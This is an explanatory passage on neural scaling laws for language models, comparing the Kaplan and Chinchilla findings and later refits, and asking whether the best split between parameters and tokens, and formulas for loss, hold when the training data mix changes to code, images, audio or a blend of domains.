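# Do Neural Scaling Laws for Model Size and Data Transfer to Choices About Data Mix?

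## What do the scaling laws say about model size and data?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will do this from the resources that go into it. Researchers get them by training many models of different sizes for different lengths of time and fitting a curve to the results. Developers mainly use them to plan very large training runs, which cost too much to do twice. They train a set of small models and use the fitted curve to choose the settings for the large one.

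The curve predicts the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

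Two resources do most of the work in the formulas: the model size N, which is the number of parameters, and the token count D, which is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Together they set the bill. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way to the prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

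C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. With C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. A choice of model size N and training tokens D is compute-optimal if no other choice with the same budget gives a lower loss. The two best-known papers disagreed about which choices are compute-optimal.

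### Kaplan: spend it on the model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When text was plentiful and only the size of the model held it back, the loss followed a power law in N. When the model was large and text was scarce, it followed another in D:

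L ≈ (N_c/N)^0.076

L ≈ (D_c/D)^0.095

N_c and D_c are fitted constants that depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are what count. In a power law each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 2^−0.076, or 0.95, for a doubling of the model and about 0.94 for a doubling of the data. Five or six per cent per doubling sounds like little, but the trend for model size ran on for six orders of magnitude. One equation joins the two, with α_N and α_D standing for the two exponents:

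L(N, D) = ((N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D)^α_D

For the budget question Kaplan and colleagues used a companion formula, in which the number of training steps S takes the place of the amount of data. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, after a batch of text.)

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

The exponent on steps is ten times the exponent on size, so a modest number of steps removes most of the second term, while the first shrinks very slowly as the model grows. The way to reach a low loss with the least compute is to stop training early, when the loss is about 10 per cent above what the model would eventually reach, and to use the compute saved on a bigger model. This predicts that the best N grows as C^0.71, and their measurements gave C^0.73. Since N × D has to equal C/6, D grows as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

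Developers acted on this, and by early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was still trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Hoffmann: grow both together

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, thought those models badly undertrained. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the optimum in three ways. They followed whole training curves and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes at each one, and found the bottom of the U-shaped curve that resulted. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses at once, the one people now call the Chinchilla law:

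L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, since the best possible network with N parameters still has a higher loss than the perfect predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since a network trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text has a higher loss than the best network of its size. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan's formula has no counterpart to E, so its predicted loss approaches zero as model size and data grow, a trend that Kaplan and colleagues knew could not continue indefinitely.

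The compute-optimal split follows from a few lines of calculus. Fix C, so that D = C/(6N), and put that into the formula. The loss now depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6/C)^β × N^β

A bigger model shrinks the second term and inflates the third, because it leaves less money for tokens. At the minimum the two effects cancel, which means that the derivative is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

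Multiply through by N, and turn 6N/C back into 1/D:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This is the balance condition. At the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = C/(6 × N_opt), which grows as C^(α/(α+β))

The exponent for N has β in its numerator, and the exponent for D has α. This is because a large α makes the size penalty fall quickly as N grows, so a small increase in N reduces it a lot and more of the added compute should go to tokens. E does not appear because a constant does not affect where a minimum lies. A and B affect how many tokens each parameter should get at a given budget, but only α and β determine how fast N and D should grow as the budget increases.

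With the fitted values, model size N should grow as C^0.46 and data D as C^0.54, where C is training compute. One of the other two methods gave an exponent of 0.50 for both, and the other gave 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

Suppose a lab gets ten times the compute. Kaplan's advice amounts to making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's is to multiply both by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The gap grows with compute. After a thousandfold increase, a lab following Kaplan's advice has roughly 150 times the parameters and six times the tokens, or about one twenty-fourth as many tokens per parameter as at the start. A lab following Hoffmann's advice has 32 times as many of both.

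DeepMind had built Gopher the old way, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a public collection of test texts. It scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1 against 54.4 on the BIG-bench tasks, where it did worse on only four of 62. Because it is a quarter of the size, it also needs a quarter of the compute to run. Chinchilla had a newer optimiser too (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), so the gap may not be due only to model size and data, and this was the only large-scale check. But the gap is wide and in the direction the formula predicts.

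### Where the disagreement came from

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two explanations for Kaplan's result. The first was the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's runs all used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens, and the losses for shorter training were measured partway through it. Those losses were higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached, because the learning rate had not fully decayed. The second explanation was model size. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million.

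Later work kept the second explanation and largely dropped the first. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the set-up one piece at a time over more than 900 runs and measured the exponent on C for the best model size. The exponent started at 0.84. Counting the compute of the network's last layer, which Kaplan had left out and which accounts for a large share of a small model's compute, lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan had also used a long warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and some small models reached their best token count before it ended. Shortening the warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one optimiser setting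 for each model size lowered it to 0.50 without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion by starting from Hoffmann's formula. Assuming the formula was correct, they applied it to models of Kaplan's sizes and counted parameters as Kaplan had, without the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Excluding embeddings matters more for small models because embeddings can make up most of a tiny model's parameters but are only a small share of a large model's.

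So Kaplan's advice was largely an artefact of small models, where computation that becomes negligible at scale is still a large share of the total. The error was hard to see in the fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced it, the misleading exponent came with an R² of 0.999. Even a near-perfect fit on small models is therefore weak evidence that a result will hold for large ones, and this applies to the data mix too.

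### What later refits corrected

Hoffmann's paper had a flaw of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published scatter plot and fitted the formula again. Their constants came out different, and the reasons turned out to be dull ones. The original fitting code had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too soon, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to throw the token term off by some 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is

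L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the old constants imply around 70 tokens per parameter, which doesn't match the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the optimum derived above is a model of 40 billion parameters with the old constants, and about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens with the new ones. The latter is very close to Chinchilla.

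The corrected formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.050 and a token penalty of 0.132, which are badly out of balance. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.082 and 0.075. Total loss falls from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla. Nearly all of that loss is irreducible, and Kaplan and Hoffmann disagree only about the small remainder.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by as much as 15 per cent from those implied by the architectures it lists. They refitted the law with three different sets of counts, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

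Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that fitting parabolas to fixed-budget runs, the most popular of Hoffmann's three methods, misplaces the optimum unless α equals β and the runs are spaced symmetrically around the true minimum. On the published data for Llama 3, Meta's model family, the parabolas overstate the best token count by about 60 per cent. Yet they estimate that this mistake costs only 6.5 per cent of the training budget, about $1.4 million for the largest Llama 3 model. Loss changes slowly around the optimum, so a plan well away from it still gets close to the minimum loss.

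The deepest revision concerns the shape of the law. Hoffmann's formula adds the two penalties, so the benefit of extra tokens is the same for a small model as for a large one. Kaplan's joint equation had tied them together. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against two large grids of training runs and found that the two do interact: raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains add up to. Their repair is a single extra exponent k:

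L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is Hoffmann's law when k = 1, and any other value of k restores the interaction. On Meta's grid, the average error in predicting the three largest runs fell from 5.2 per cent to 0.7. On the other grid, which came from an earlier study, the error for the largest runs fell only slightly (2.5 to 2.3), though the gain was clear for runs that extended only one of the two quantities. The derivation above still holds, because whatever minimises the bracket also minimises its k-th power. But the fitted constants change, and at the compute scale of the largest current models, the two laws' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of a hundred. Twenty tokens per parameter is a sound summary of Hoffmann's experiments, but it is much less certain far beyond their scale.

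Developers in 2025 and 2026 treat the rule as a reference point more than an instruction. Czech and colleagues report that the largest model in a family often still trains near the compute-optimal point, while developers deliberately overtrain the small and medium ones. C counts only training compute, but a small model also uses less compute each time it is run, so it can be worthwhile to keep training it even when a larger model would make better use of the training compute. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the training text of the Llama 3 models at up to 15 trillion tokens. That is about 37 tokens per parameter for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. A model a tenth of the size, trained on the same text, would get about 370. Videau and colleagues note that labs also tend to keep their chosen ratio constant as they scale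 up.

### Where the mix comes in

N, D and C don't describe what the tokens contain. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two bodies of text with the same number of tokens can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty and relevance to later tasks. It also says that the optimum depends on the whole experimental set-up behind the fit, not just on C.

Training text nearly always comes from several places. A domain is one such source or type of data, such as web pages, computer code, Wikipedia or text in Finnish. The mix is the composition of the whole, and the domain weights, written h, are the shares of tokens from each domain, which add up to one. Hoffmann's mix, which all the scaling runs shared, was 45 per cent filtered web text, 30 per cent books, 10 per cent from a second web collection called C4, 10 per cent news, 4 per cent code from GitHub and 1 per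 cent Wikipedia, so h = (0.45, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01). The number of tokens from a domain is its weight times D. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens included 420 billion from books, 56 billion of code and 14 billion from Wikipedia.

Since h never varied in those runs, E, A, B, α and β are constants of that mix, and another mix could shift any of them. If only E shifts, the loss changes but the best split between parameters and tokens stays the same. If A or B shifts, the best number of tokens per parameter changes by the same factor at every compute budget. If α or β shifts, parameters and tokens should grow at different rates than under the original mix, so a plan based on the original exponents becomes less accurate as scale increases.

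The weights are also more awkward to optimise than N and D. More parameters and more tokens both help, so the only question is how to trade one against the other. With weights, more code always means less of something else, and whether that helps depends on what the model is for. A developer also cannot choose the weights by comparing each model's loss on its own training mix, because highly repetitive text would give a low loss simply by being easy to predict. The developer needs to compare the models on a fixed target, meaning the data or tasks on which the model should do well.

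The claim that scaling laws "transfer" to the data mix can mean four different things. First, it can mean that the best split between N and D stays the same when the mix changes, so a developer who doubles the share of code can keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Second, it can mean that a similar formula, with h among its inputs, predicts the loss of a mix that nobody has trained on, much as Hoffmann's predicts the loss of a model that nobody has built. Third, it can mean that the best mix for small models is also best for the large one. Developers would most like this meaning to be true, but Kaplan's exponent is a reason to check it. Fourth, it can mean that all of this still holds outside the clean conditions of the original experiments, when good sources are too small to use without repetition (Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times) and when the developer cares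 about performance on real tasks rather than loss.

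## Does the best split between parameters and tokens survive a change of data?

Suppose a lab has found from small runs on web text that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for its budget, and it now wants half of its training data to be code. Whether it can keep that ratio depends on which constants in Hoffmann's formula change with the data, because some affect the best split much more than others.

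### Which constants move the split

Dividing the formula for D_opt by the one for N_opt gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The formula for the best ratio of parameters to tokens does not contain E, and A and B appear only in the factor that does not depend on C. A data mix that changes only A or B therefore shifts the best ratio by the same factor at every compute budget.

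The shift can be large. If α = β = 1/3, which is close to what most studies measure for text, the power 2/(α+β) is 3 and the C term disappears, so the ratio is (B/A)^3. If the new mix doubles B, the best ratio rises by a factor of 8, from 20 tokens per parameter to 160. At the same budget, the best model then has about a third as many parameters and trains on 2.8 times as many tokens. A 26 per cent rise in B doubles the ratio. Doubling A divides the ratio by 8, and doubling both A and B leaves it unchanged.

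When α and β differ, the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes as the compute budget grows. With α = 0.36 and β = 0.30, for example, the ratio grows as C^0.09, or by about 23 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute.

A full test on a new corpus therefore has to measure both the growth rates of N and D and the ratio between them. Many published tests report only one of these.

### Kaplan changed only the test text

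Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one corpus, WebText2, which consists of web pages whose links on Reddit had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. They measured the loss on held-out WebText2 and on four other kinds of text: a books corpus, Common Crawl (a very large general crawl of the web), English Wikipedia and a collection of books from the internet. On all four, the loss fell with model size as a power law, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. They describe the gap in loss between WebText2 and the other texts as "roughly constant" in the paper's summary, but as "very slowly growing" in the caption under the plot.

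This experiment changed the test data but not the training mix. It shows that as models trained on pages linked from Reddit get bigger, they also get better at predicting Wikipedia, at about the same rate. It can't show what would have happened if a tenth of the training text had come from Wikipedia, because no run used that mix. Models trained on it might have a lower loss on Wikipedia at every size, a loss that falls faster with size, or a different best number of tokens per parameter.

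The result does support the narrower claim that a developer with a fixed mix would not need a separate split for each target. If the gap between the losses on WebText2 and Wikipedia is constant, the same N and D minimise both. Kaplan and colleagues tied their fitted numbers to WebText2, and conjectured only that the form of their equation relating N and D might carry over to other kinds of data.

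### Hoffmann changed the training data, twice

Hoffmann and colleagues used one data mix, MassiveText, for all their main scaling runs. In an appendix they repeated the fixed-budget analysis on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and on code from GitHub, using four compute budgets instead of nine. On C4 the best N and the best D both grew as C^0.50. On GitHub N grew as C^0.53 and D as C^0.47. The same method on MassiveText had given 0.49 and 0.51. When they refitted it on random subsets of the data, the middle 80 per cent of the estimates for N ran from 0.46 to 0.53, so the GitHub exponent for N is at the upper edge of the sampling noise. They concluded that their findings were "independent of the dataset" as long as training makes no more than one pass over it.

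This tested a large change in training data, since the share of code went from 4 per cent to 100. But they estimated the loss from the training text, so they judged the code models on code and the web models on web text. That gives the best split for a model that only has to predict code. It may not apply to a developer who raises the share of code from 4 per cent to 20 and still cares about the same target as before. They also compared growth rates, which don't show whether code needs 20 tokens per parameter or 160.

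The condition about a single pass held for the scaling runs, which used fewer tokens than the whole corpus contained. It did not hold for all of Chinchilla's data. With 1.4 trillion tokens to find, Hoffmann and colleagues also had to adjust the mix that Gopher had used:

| Domain | Share for Gopher | Share for Chinchilla | Passes in Chinchilla's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (filtered web text) | 48% | 45% | 1.24 |
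| Books | 27% | 30% | 0.75 |
| C4 | 10% | 10% | 0.77 |
| News | 10% | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub | 3% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 1% | 3.40 |

At Gopher's share of 2 per cent, Chinchilla would have gone through Wikipedia almost seven times. So the best-known test of the scaling law changed the mix along with N and D. The shifts are at most three percentage points, so they are an unlikely cause of Chinchilla's lead, but there is no Chinchilla run with Gopher's shares to rule them out. A developer also can't always choose D first and the mix afterwards, because a larger token budget can use up the smaller sources.

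### Web text and general mixes, 2023 to 2025

*Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) tested the figure of 20 tokens per parameter on another mix. Its seven models, of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, were all trained at about that ratio on the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, books and GitHub. The paper compared them with Pythia, a public family of models that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model therefore had 107 tokens per parameter, and its loss was well above what the Cerebras models would have reached with the same compute. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had 25 tokens per parameter, and its loss was only 0.3 per cent above the Cerebras level for the same compute. When Dey and colleagues varied the ratio, the best results came at 20 to 30 tokens per parameter,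 and the loss was nearly flat up to 40.

That is good evidence that the ratio found on MassiveText also suits the Pile, although Pythia differs from the Cerebras models in its network design and tokeniser as well. We can learn little from it about growth rates, because every Cerebras model had the same ratio by design.

In 2024, Porian and colleagues ran their reconstruction of the Kaplan–Hoffmann dispute on two corpora chosen to resemble those in the original papers. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens from Reddit links, like Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb has about 600 billion from Common Crawl, like the largest part of Hoffmann's. Over the course of the reconstruction, the exponent for N fell from 0.84 to 0.50 on RefinedWeb and from 0.86 to 0.52 on OpenWebText2, and the two corpora were within 0.03 of each other at every step. The difference in text therefore does not explain why Kaplan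 and Hoffmann disagreed. The best ratio was also similar, at 11 to 22 tokens per parameter on OpenWebText2 and 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb, even though Porian and colleagues had tuned the training settings only on RefinedWeb.

Both corpora are web text, so this is a mild change of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) covers a similar range with over 500 models. Within this one set-up, the best ratio stayed at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter across two large pools of web pages and several methods of selecting the most useful documents. That is about half of Hoffmann's figure of 20, but in the formula a drop of only about 20 per cent in B/A halves the ratio. Network design and optimiser settings can also shift A and B that much, so the difference may have nothing to do with the data.

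### Code is where the studies disagree

The first doubts that the best split is universal came from comparing easy text with hard text. The Chinese lab DeepSeek compared datasets of different quality in its 2024 paper *DeepSeek LLM*. According to *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024), which calls the comparison cursory, the exponent for model size was higher on cleaner data. DeepSeek's explanation was that good text is more logical and easier to predict after enough training, so extra parameters would be a better use of compute than extra tokens. The gzip paper found the same pattern, with the best split shifting towards tokens as a corpus gets harder to compress with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It also reads Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for GitHub code, 0.53 and 0.47, as a sign that code differs from ordinary language, although Hoffmann and colleagues had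 taken them as a sign that the two are alike.

Code is easy to predict, so on this account it should favour parameters. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, found the opposite. They trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated GitHub code, and measured the loss on a separate set of production code. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to their results, came out as

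L(N, D) = 0.219 + 534/N^0.485 + 76/D^0.298

The irreducible loss is about an eighth of what refits of Hoffmann's data give, though the two values are not strictly comparable because the tokenisers differ. The algebra shows that the irreducible loss does not affect the split, but the gap between the exponents does. Here N should grow as C^0.38 and D as C^0.62, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 70 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute.

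Luo and colleagues preferred a more flexible formula, the Farseer law, in which the exponents themselves depend on model size. It put the best ratio at 150 for a budget of 5.36 × 10^21 operations, larger than any in the fit. They then spent that budget three ways:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
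| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

These runs are the strongest evidence in the paper because they don't depend on either formula being right, but they only bracket the optimum. A parabola through the three losses, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, has its lowest point near 80. Parabolas can misplace an optimum, but even 80 is four times Hoffmann's figure.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to repetition. Most new code repeats patterns the model has already learned, so a developer needs a lot of it to reach new ones, while a larger model can learn how simple constructs combine into complex programs. They did not test this explanation directly. Still, it shows why predictability may be a poor guide to the best split, since a corpus can have a low irreducible loss and yet take a long time to learn from.

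Hoffmann and colleagues may have got such a different result from GitHub data because they measured training loss, while Luo and colleagues tested on code from another source, where a model gains nothing from boilerplate that recurs in its training files. The two groups also cleaned their code and tuned their runs differently. Nobody has run both versions side by side, so the growth rates for code remain in dispute. Luo and colleagues compared the ratio directly, but Hoffmann and colleagues published no ratio for code to compare with theirs.

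### Tokens may be the wrong unit

Part of the ratio's dependence on the corpus may come from counting text in tokens, the pieces into which a tokeniser cuts it. The number of bytes per token (a byte is roughly one letter in English) varies with the language and the tokeniser. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports experiments that varied this number. At the best split, the number of parameters grew in proportion to the bytes of training text, but not to the number of tokens. For English, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter.

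Sixty bytes per parameter is 15 tokens per parameter if a token covers four bytes, and 20 if it covers three. If a lab added a language that its tokeniser splits into short pieces, its best number of tokens per parameter would rise even if the best number of bytes stayed the same. Counting in bytes removes this source of variation, but it does not make the ratio universal, because the best number of bytes also varied by language.

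### Images and sound

Adding images to the training data is a bigger change than swapping one kind of text for another. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together from the start. Each model's training data included 250 billion tokens of ordinary text from the same recipe, plus up to 75 billion tokens of web pages and captions that contain images, so the ratio of multimodal tokens to text tokens ran from 0 to 0.3. Shukor and colleagues had earlier fitted a single loss to all the data, whereas Wu and colleagues fitted one for ordinary text and another for the words that accompany images.

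Wu and colleagues found that for ordinary text, the best N grew as about C^0.65 and the best D as C^0.35 at every ratio they tried. For the multimodal data, the exponent for N fell from 0.686 at a ratio of 0.1 to 0.622 at 0.3. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 4.9 times as large at the lower ratio and 4.2 times as large at the higher one. They call the change modest, which seems right. They never varied the mix within the text, so their result shows that the text split is stable when images are added to the data, but not whether it stays stable when, say, books replace web pages.

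The value of 0.65 is less reliable than its stability across mixes. The models had only 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, and the count left out embeddings, an omission that Pearce and Song showed inflates the exponent at small sizes. Every model also had the same warm-up and the same batch of 8 million tokens, and Porian and colleagues found that both practices raise the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately distorted Hoffmann's parameter counts and found that additive and systematic errors could most easily bend the flat trend in tokens per parameter. Comparisons between Wu's mixes are more reliable because these problems affect all of them.

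Wu and colleagues also estimated that a model with a multimodal ratio of 0.3 needed about 17 per cent more compute in total to match the text loss of a text-only model. The multimodal data added 30 per cent more tokens but raised compute by less than that, so it had replaced some of the ordinary text. The estimate assumes that the mix changes a single constant and leaves the irreducible loss and the exponent unchanged, much like the case in which only A and B change. The researchers built that assumption into the fit, so the fit can't confirm it.

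*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) fits each medium separately and finds a sharper contrast. For text, α and β are both 0.34, so N and D each grow as C^0.50. Images give the same even growth. For audio, α is 0.32 and β is 0.52. The token penalty shrinks quickly as audio accumulates, so more of the extra compute should go to parameters, with N growing as C^0.62 and D as C^0.38. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the best audio model would be about 72 times as large and would train on 14 times as many tokens, while for text both would grow about 32 times. The text exponents are almost exactly those in the worked example above, so doubling B would multiply the best ratio of tokens to parameters by 7.7.

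### What a wrong ratio costs

For web text and broad mixes like the Pile, a developer can reasonably adopt Hoffmann's rule that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. The rule has held on several corpora, and the large departures from it came from faults in the experimental set-up. It is doubtful for pure code and looks wrong for audio. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to a corpus, tokeniser and training method, and careful studies of web text alone put the best ratio anywhere from 10 to 22.

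Small errors in the ratio of tokens to parameters matter little. With α = β = 1/3, a ratio that is off by a factor of two raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 1 per cent, which about 4 per cent more compute would offset. A ratio that is off by a factor of eight raises it by 6 per cent, and offsetting that takes 42 per cent more compute. In Luo's runs, the loss above the fitted floor was about 9 per cent higher at 20 tokens per parameter than at 150, which suggests that the real penalty can be of this order.

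A lab that moves a few per cent of its tokens from web pages to books can probably keep its old ratio of tokens to parameters, but one that changes a general mix to mostly code should measure the ratio again. If it assumes that the exponents stay the same, it can use small models at a single compute budget, because a change in A and B shifts the ratio by the same factor at every scale. If the exponents have changed too, as Luo and colleagues' fit implies for code, it will need runs at several compute budgets, and the number of tokens per parameter measured on small models will be too low for the large one.

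## Can a formula predict the loss of a mix nobody has trained?

A lab with seven sources of text that sets each source's weight to a multiple of one eighth has 3,003 mixes to choose from, and it can usually train the full-size model on only one. It can, however, fit a formula to the losses of small models trained on a few dozen mixes, then search for the weights with the lowest predicted loss. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) call this the prediction-based approach. The alternative is to adjust the mix while training a small model, then use the result to train the large one.

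In the basic version, model size N and token count D stay fixed and only the mix h varies. This is easier in one way than using Hoffmann's Chinchilla law to predict the loss of models larger than any in the fit. Each domain's weight lies between 0 and 1, so a few well-spread mixes surround most of the untested ones. But the loss on a varied target usually falls and then rises as one domain's weight grows, so a power law, which only falls, can't fit the whole curve.

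### Counting only a domain's own tokens

The simplest guess is that the loss on a domain depends only on the tokens drawn from that domain. If L_i is the loss on held-out text from domain i, Hoffmann's token term, with h_i × D in place of D, gives

L_i = E_i + B_i/(h_i × D)^β_i

If this were right, a model trained on a trillion tokens, a tenth of them code, would predict code exactly as well as a model of the same size trained only on 100 billion tokens of code. Mixes would then be easy to plan, because a lab would need three coefficients per domain and could measure them by training on each domain alone.

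A power law in the mix weights predicts an infinite loss when any weight is zero. But real models have a finite loss on text they never trained on, because some of what they learn from other text carries over. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rejected power laws for this reason.

Adding data from another source can also reduce accuracy. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) tested this with small classifiers that predict people's income level, comparing those trained on 4,000 records from South Dakota with those trained on the same records plus 12,000 from California. Adding the California records lowered accuracy on South Dakotans by 2.5 to 3.5 per cent for four of the five kinds of model, whereas the simplest guess would be no change, since the South Dakota data stayed the same.

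### How to score a prediction

To test a formula, researchers train a few mixes that they left out of the fit and compare the measured loss with the predicted one. The usual score is the mean relative error. For each test, take

|measured loss − predicted loss| / measured loss

and average the results. If the formula gives 2.47 and the measured loss is 2.50, the relative error is 1.2 per cent.

Changing the mix moves only part of the loss, so a small percentage error can still be large compared with the differences between mixes. In one of Ye's experiments, losses on web text ranged from about 3.0 to 3.3 across all the mixes. Guessing the midpoint every time would have given an average error of 0.10, or about 3 per cent, without using any information about the mix. A useful formula needs an error well below 1 per cent on data like this.

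### Hashimoto: information from several sources

Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, studied this problem in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. He predicted a model's excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest it could reach, from the number of training examples and the share from each source.

Hashimoto took the form of the law from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics about which measurements to take. In linear regression, each source adds information about the unknown coefficients in proportion to its share, and the expected error is inversely proportional to the total information. With two sources and one coefficient to learn, the error is proportional to 1/(n(λ_1h_1 + λ_2h_2)), where n is the number of examples, each h is a source's share, and each λ measures how informative that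 source is. His law is a more general rational function (one polynomial divided by another).

In the two-source case, a bad source is less useful than a good one, but adding data never hurts. In Hashimoto's experiments, too, the loss only fell as he added examples, even when their composition was a poor match for the test data. The South Dakota result shows that adding data can sometimes hurt.

He reports that a few training runs are enough to fit the law. On two standard tasks, it explained about 90 per cent of the variation in performance (r² of 0.9) well outside the range of the fit. On the harder tasks of translation and question answering, it explained about 83 per cent, while many rival methods did worse than random guessing. But all of these were small supervised tasks. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) also points to evidence that when sources differ in quality, the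 loss falls at different rates for different mixes, so a law with a single exponent extrapolates badly.

### The exponential law

Ye and colleagues began with two domains from the Pile: GitHub code and Pile-CC, which is web text from Common Crawl. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with five shares of code from 25 to 75 per cent. When they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain and took the logarithm, the result was a straight line in the domain's weight. For more domains, they extended this to

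L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 h_1 + t_i2 h_2 + … + t_im h_m)

Here c_i is the part of the loss on domain i that changing the mix cannot remove at this model size and token count, k_i sets the scale, and t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. Each domain has m + 2 coefficients, for a total of m² + 2m.

If the whole mix is domain j, the removable part of the loss is k_i × exp(t_ij). For a blend, the law assumes that the removable loss is the weighted geometric mean of these single-domain values, meaning their product after each is raised to the power of its weight. If a model trained only on web text has a removable loss of 1.2 on code and one trained only on code has 0.1, an even mix should have √(1.2 × 0.1), or about 0.35.

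The mixes alone determine only the differences between the t values, not their signs. The weights add up to one, so raising every t in the formula by 1 and dividing k_i by e gives exactly the same predictions. Ye and colleagues read a negative t_ij as help from domain j and a positive one as harm, but a low t_ij means only that a token from domain j does more for domain i than a token from elsewhere would.

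The interactions among five broad parts of the Pile were mostly weak, and the loss on each domain depended mainly on its own weight in the mix. But training on dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and training on symbolic data (code and mathematics) raised the loss on prose.

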